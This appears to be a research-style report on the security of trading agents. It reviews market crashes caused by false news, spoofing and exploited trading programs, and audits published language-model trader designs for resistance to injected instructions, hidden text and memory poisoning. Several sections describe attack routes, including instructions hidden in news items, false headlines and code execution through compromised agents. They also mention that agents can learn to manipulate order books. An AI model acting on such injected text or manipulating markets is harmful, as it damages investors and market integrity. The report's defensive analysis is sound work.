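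Many people blamed programs that read social media. Such programs existed. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) reports that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news in a form that trading software could score, and that the technology firm StreamBase had let clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009. But Eric Hunsader of the market-data firm Nanex found that high-frequency traders did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. Most algorithms respond within milliseconds, so he thought people had sold first and programs that follow prices had then joined in.

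The delay isn't conclusive, because a program that waits until many users have shared a tweet would also react late. Users retweeted the message 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to the University at Buffalo's (2015) description of a study of the crash. Many analysts in that study blamed high-frequency traders that take signals from social media, but the university says nobody knows exactly what caused the fall.

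The two explanations call for different defences. Checking the source of a tweet would stop a program that trades on news, but not one that sells because the price is falling.

Regulators called for action before the question was settled. A week after the crash, Chilton (2013) cited it in *Meltdown Moments* to argue for tighter regulation of high-frequency traders. Chilton was a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets. The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, called for the agency to finish a consultation paper on automated trading, according to Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*. The CFTC proposed binding rules in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020.

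The hackers belonged to the Syrian Electronic Army, which claimed to support the government of Bashar al-Assad. The Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* lists the tweet among the group's attacks. Their declared aim was political, and an attacker with such an aim may move a market without making profitable trades that investigators could trace.

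### The false tariff headline of 2025

On the morning of 7 April 2025, a Fox News interviewer asked White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause on its new tariffs. Hassett answered that the president would decide. Within two hours, posts on X claimed that President Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. CNBC showed the claim in a banner, and Reuters published a report citing CNBC.

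A false headline about a tariff pause moved the Dow Jones index from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, and the index fell back to a loss of 629 when the White House denied the story (Jones, 2025, *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock market jump*). The market gained and lost an estimated $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18 (GBH, 2025, *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion dollar market swings*).

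The posts on X may not have started the rise. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that prices began to climb at 10:09, while the earliest posts it could locate appeared at 10:11. CNBC later said it had aired the unconfirmed claim while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time". The rising market therefore helped spread the claim, which then gave traders a reason to buy.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the buying came from software. NBC News states that many investors use programs that scan headlines for trading signals, so it is plausible that algorithms contributed. People also reacted, and traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering by about 10:12.

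The false report of a Trump tariff pause seems to have been a mistake, not an attack. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces the headline to one person's misreading of Hassett's answer. The cause makes no difference to a trading agent, which receives the same false text either way.

The episode also shows how a rule requiring a second source can fail. CNBC and Reuters both carried the claim. 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs Blames X* reports that Benzinga, a financial news service, also carried it and blamed X for the error. An agent that counted outlets would have found three, although Reuters had taken the claim from CNBC. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false headline still crashed the price in 88 percent of runs when the second-source check failed for half of the 400 agents.

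Two days later, on Wednesday, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs for countries other than China. Monday's false headline was almost the same as the true one, which makes this a real example of the problem that text-only filters face.

### Programs that deceive and programs that others deceive

The futures trader Michael Coscia used software to spoof several American and European markets in 2011. The software placed a small order that he wanted to fill and large orders on the other side of the order book, which it cancelled within a fraction of a second. A federal jury in Chicago convicted him of fraud and spoofing in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. His was the first criminal conviction under a ban on spoofing that Congress passed in 2010.

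The court records establish that the defendant used an algorithm, and the program's design helped to prove that he intended to cancel the large orders. They don't establish how much of the loss fell on other algorithms. Prosecutors didn't need to prove that, because the offence depends on the intent behind an order, regardless of who reads it. Wang and colleagues' simulations address what the records leave out, the effect of spoofing on traders who learn from the order book.

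A Norwegian case is the clearest example of people exploiting a trading program. Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the broker Interactive Brokers, ran a program that quoted prices for thinly traded shares in Oslo. Two day traders noticed that it changed its quotes after each trade, but that the trade's size had little effect on the change, so they could move the quotes with small trades and profit from larger ones. A court in Oslo convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

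The day traders' method resembles the adversarial policy that Ataiefard and Hemmati trained, but the traders had only public quotes and their own trades. This was enough because the program reacted so predictably. The acquittal shows that exploiting a program's weakness is not always illegal.

### Language models with access to brokerage accounts

None of these four cases is a confirmed attack on a language-model trader holding real money. The experiments on such traders used historical prices, simulated markets or fixed prompts, so they show what an attacker could do, not how often anyone has tried. A successful attack might also go unrecognised. Wang and Saxena point out that losses from a corrupted memory would look like ordinary market noise.

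Agentic Trading, Robinhood's service for outside agents, was in beta in 2026. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model call other companies' software. Wang and Saxena write in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed Robinhood. Their other paper reports that Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

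The number of accounts alone is a poor measure of the risk. Some of these agents may rarely trade, may not read news, or may ask the customer before each order. A false report about one company also affects only the agents that hold its shares or might buy them.

A small number of agents may still be enough to move a small company's shares. Wang and Saxena simulated agents that each held 300 shares of a thinly traded $100 stock and made decisions like those of DeepSeek V4 Flash. With 200 agents, a false headline made the price fall by at least 5 percent in 92 percent of runs. Those agents held about $6 million of stock in total, and 200 is only 0.13 percent of 150,000. But they all held the same stock and acted within four minutes, and nearly all of them received the headline. The simulation doesn't show how often real accounts would meet those conditions.

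Because the model sets the size of each order, a customer's most useful safeguard is a limit that the broker enforces on its own systems.

### Fifteen published designs

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviews academic designs for language-model traders. Wang and Saxena searched six major security and machine-learning conferences, preprints, and the references of relevant papers, and found 127 candidates from January 2023 to March 2026. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts and kept 40 papers. They dropped 25 that contained no autonomous decision-maker, such as surveys, benchmarks and simulations, which left 15 trading schemes. The selection omits some agents that appeared only at finance, data-mining or language-processing venues.

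They rated each scheme on nine criteria, four for behaviour in a crash and five for security:

| Criterion | No credit | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees a crash | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Reacts quickly without waiting for the language model | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Contains losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recovers after a crash | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Resists false or manipulated news | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Resists injected instructions | 2 | 12 | 1 |
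| Prevents misuse of its tools | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Protects its memory | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Keeps a compromised agent from harming others | 6 | 7 | 2 |

To get full credit for handling news, a scheme had to record where an item came from and confirm it with another source. No scheme did both, and according to the detailed findings, none did either. Eight schemes got partial credit, six of them for combining signals through methods such as voting, ranking or debate. The other two used curated or simulated inputs. Combining signals can reduce the effect of one bad source, but it doesn't establish whether a report is true.

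All nine full ratings in the table went to designs that lacked the vulnerable part. For example, Alpha-GPT 2.0 looks for trading ideas and leaves execution to people, so a compromised copy cannot place orders. This protection is unavailable to anyone who wants an agent to trade on its own.

The ratings are based on papers rather than running systems, so a scheme received no credit for a safeguard its developers had built if the paper gave no evidence of it. The ratings also depend on judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model repeat the assessment, 53 percent of its individual judgements differed from those of the human reviewers. The cases where no scheme received full credit are more informative than small differences between schemes.

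Most of these designs are also slow. TradingAgents took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision in its fastest configuration. If it had started analysing the Associated Press tweet immediately, it would have finished after the market hit bottom, so selling would have locked in a loss or achieved nothing. *Fake News, Real Crashes* describes a language-model agent as reasoning in milliseconds, which does not fit this measurement.

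### What the released code contains

The code for seven of the 15 schemes was public, and Wang and Saxena compared it with the papers. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, examine each release three times and cite the lines that supported its ratings. They also ran a separate search for known patterns to find orders, risk limits and other important operations. The code and the paper received the same rating in 39 of 63 cases. But the model had seen the papers' ratings before it examined the code, so this was not a fully independent check.

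The code scored better than the paper in 21 cases, in ten of them because the released code had no way to send orders to a broker. Those ten higher ratings therefore apply to research prototypes, and the risk returns when a user connects one to a brokerage account.

No release enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss was a field the model filled in as part of its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but its release contained neither, so users who want these safeguards would have to add them.

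The audit also found that ContestTrade and FinRobot could run code written by the language model directly on the user's computer. If an attacker hid instructions in a news item and the model followed them, the attacker might be able to run code on that computer as well as influence the next trade. FinMem, FinAgent, FinRobot and TradingAgents stored text for later use without checking it, so a false item could keep affecting decisions after it had left the news feed.

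These findings matter because people copy research code. TradingAgents had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by October 2026, but a star is a bookmark, and nobody knows how many of the people who starred it use it to trade real money. Developers who connect the code to a broker can add limits when they do so, so deployed versions may have limits that the releases lack.

A newer model does not fill these gaps. TradingAgents now defaults to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but the developer or the broker has to supply any limit that software enforces outside the model.

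### What practitioners and their software do

Rizvani and colleagues wanted to know whether the news-driven trader in their backtest, which lost up to 17.7 points of return, resembled systems in use. In September 2025, they sent a questionnaire to 83 people in financial technology and received 27 valid responses. Twelve respondents worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds, and about half of the 27 were quantitative researchers.

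Nineteen of the 27 respondents said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. But when asked about their own current or planned uses, nine chose news sentiment scoring and nine chose signal generation. Thirteen used or planned to use AI to summarise research, where a person can read the result before anyone trades.

Twenty-four respondents thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into making a wrong trade. They were giving an opinion, not reporting attacks they had experienced. The question covered manipulated news in general, so the answers don't show whether respondents expected hidden text or look-alike letters specifically.

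The sample was small, and the researchers chose whom to invite. Even if the sample had been random, nine answers out of 27 would be consistent with a true share of about 17 to 54 percent. People who worry about AI security may also have been more willing to reply. Rizvani and colleagues do not generalise from the survey and use it only to show that some practitioners find their scenario plausible.

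They also tested software that collects text from web pages. Three popular libraries, Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio, passed on text that a browser would hide from readers, while a fourth, newspaper3k, removed it. None of the four converted look-alike letters to ordinary ones by default. These are general tools for extracting text, so whoever builds the trading system is responsible for cleaning it.

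The researchers judged Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB vulnerable because these platforms did little to clean text from web pages. An altered headline could therefore reach a user's model through the platform, though whether it then caused a trade would depend on the user's own code. The researchers notified the maintainers.

Many firms get their news from data providers instead of collecting web pages themselves. Sixteen respondents said that providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for their models. Rizvani and colleagues did not know whether those providers remove hidden text or look-alike letters. Refinitiv says in its terms of service that it does not guarantee its data to be free of errors, which could make it hard for a customer to recover losses from an altered headline.

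### A threat analysis of an energy market

Wrong orders that control something physical can do more than lose money. *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm* (Patel, 2021) describes a study of FLEXIMAREX, a prototype marketplace in which households, companies and energy providers would trade promises to use more or less electricity at a given time. Each participant could subscribe to a "smartbot", a reinforcement-learning agent that would buy, sell or store energy. Samuel Marchal of the security company F-Secure carried out the analysis.

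He identified five goals for an attacker. The first was to push energy prices up or down for profit. The second was to stop a participant's agent from selling, so that the participant's batteries filled up and new energy went to waste, and then demand a ransom. The third and fourth were to harm a particular provider or overload a regional grid by making many agents buy at once. The fifth was to copy someone's trading algorithm by recording its answers to many queries, which would not require changing any of its decisions.

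How an attacker would mislead the agents depends on how many they want to affect. To mislead one agent, they could falsify the data from the device that measures that household's electricity production and consumption. Doing this for thousands of households would be difficult, so an attacker who wanted to disrupt the grid would more likely target the marketplace's data, which every agent reads. Before customers receive the agents, an attacker could also tamper with the simulator or software libraries that developers use to train them.

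Marchal suggests that a single compromised agent might be enough to manipulate prices, but that could work only if its orders were large compared with the rest of the market. Marchal did not attack a working system, so the study has no data on success rates or losses. Its main recommendation, to protect the data, libraries and simulators that many agents share, also applies to stock traders who use the same news feed or open-source code.

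### Manipulation law and supervision

Spreading false news to move a price was illegal long before language models could read news. American securities law prohibits false statements about important facts in connection with trading if the speaker intends to deceive. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation also covers people who spread false or misleading information, including rumours, when they ought to have known it was false. An invented report of a chief executive's arrest can break these rules whether people or programs read it.

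The two systems differ more on deceptive orders. American futures law treats an order as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it. The European rules cover orders likely to give a false impression of supply, demand or price, and regulators don't always have to prove intent. The difference matters for agents that learn by trial and error. Cartea and colleagues argue that such agents can learn to manipulate an order book even if nobody intended it. A prosecutor in a spoofing case like Coscia's would have to show what the agent's developer or operator intended.

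Firms must also control their own systems. American brokers that provide access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. European firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems and set limits on their orders. These rules apply whatever kind of model chose the order, but they do not require an agent to check that news is true. An agent could put a customer's whole account into one company's shares because of a false report without exceeding any of these limits.

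American exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes, but this might not stop a sell-off by slow agents. When Wang and Saxena added this rule to their simulation, the false headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

A faster brake worked better. It froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, and reduced the average drop after the headline from about 9.6 to 1.1 percent. It also produced false alarms. With 400 agents that traded like Gemini 3.5 Flash, it halted trading an average of 2.4 times an hour when there was no shock.

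Ordinary stop-loss orders, which sell a share when its price falls to a set level, made the simulated crashes much worse. With a threshold of 3 percent, they turned 400 of 450 shocks into falls of more than half the share's value, because each forced sale lowered the price and triggered other agents' stop-losses. A rule that stopped agents from trading after the same loss did not have this effect. A stop-loss can still protect one small account, but it becomes dangerous when many agents hold the same share and use similar thresholds.

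Supervisors and lawmakers have begun to address these risks. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. In December 2025, FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, listed AI agents acting without human approval or beyond their intended authority as a risk. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions, some about correlated decisions by trading agents at registered brokers.

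Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 percent of American banks had no emergency shut-off for AI models or no procedure for reporting their failures. The survey covered banks' AI models in general, so it doesn't show how many brokers could quickly stop a customer's trading agent.
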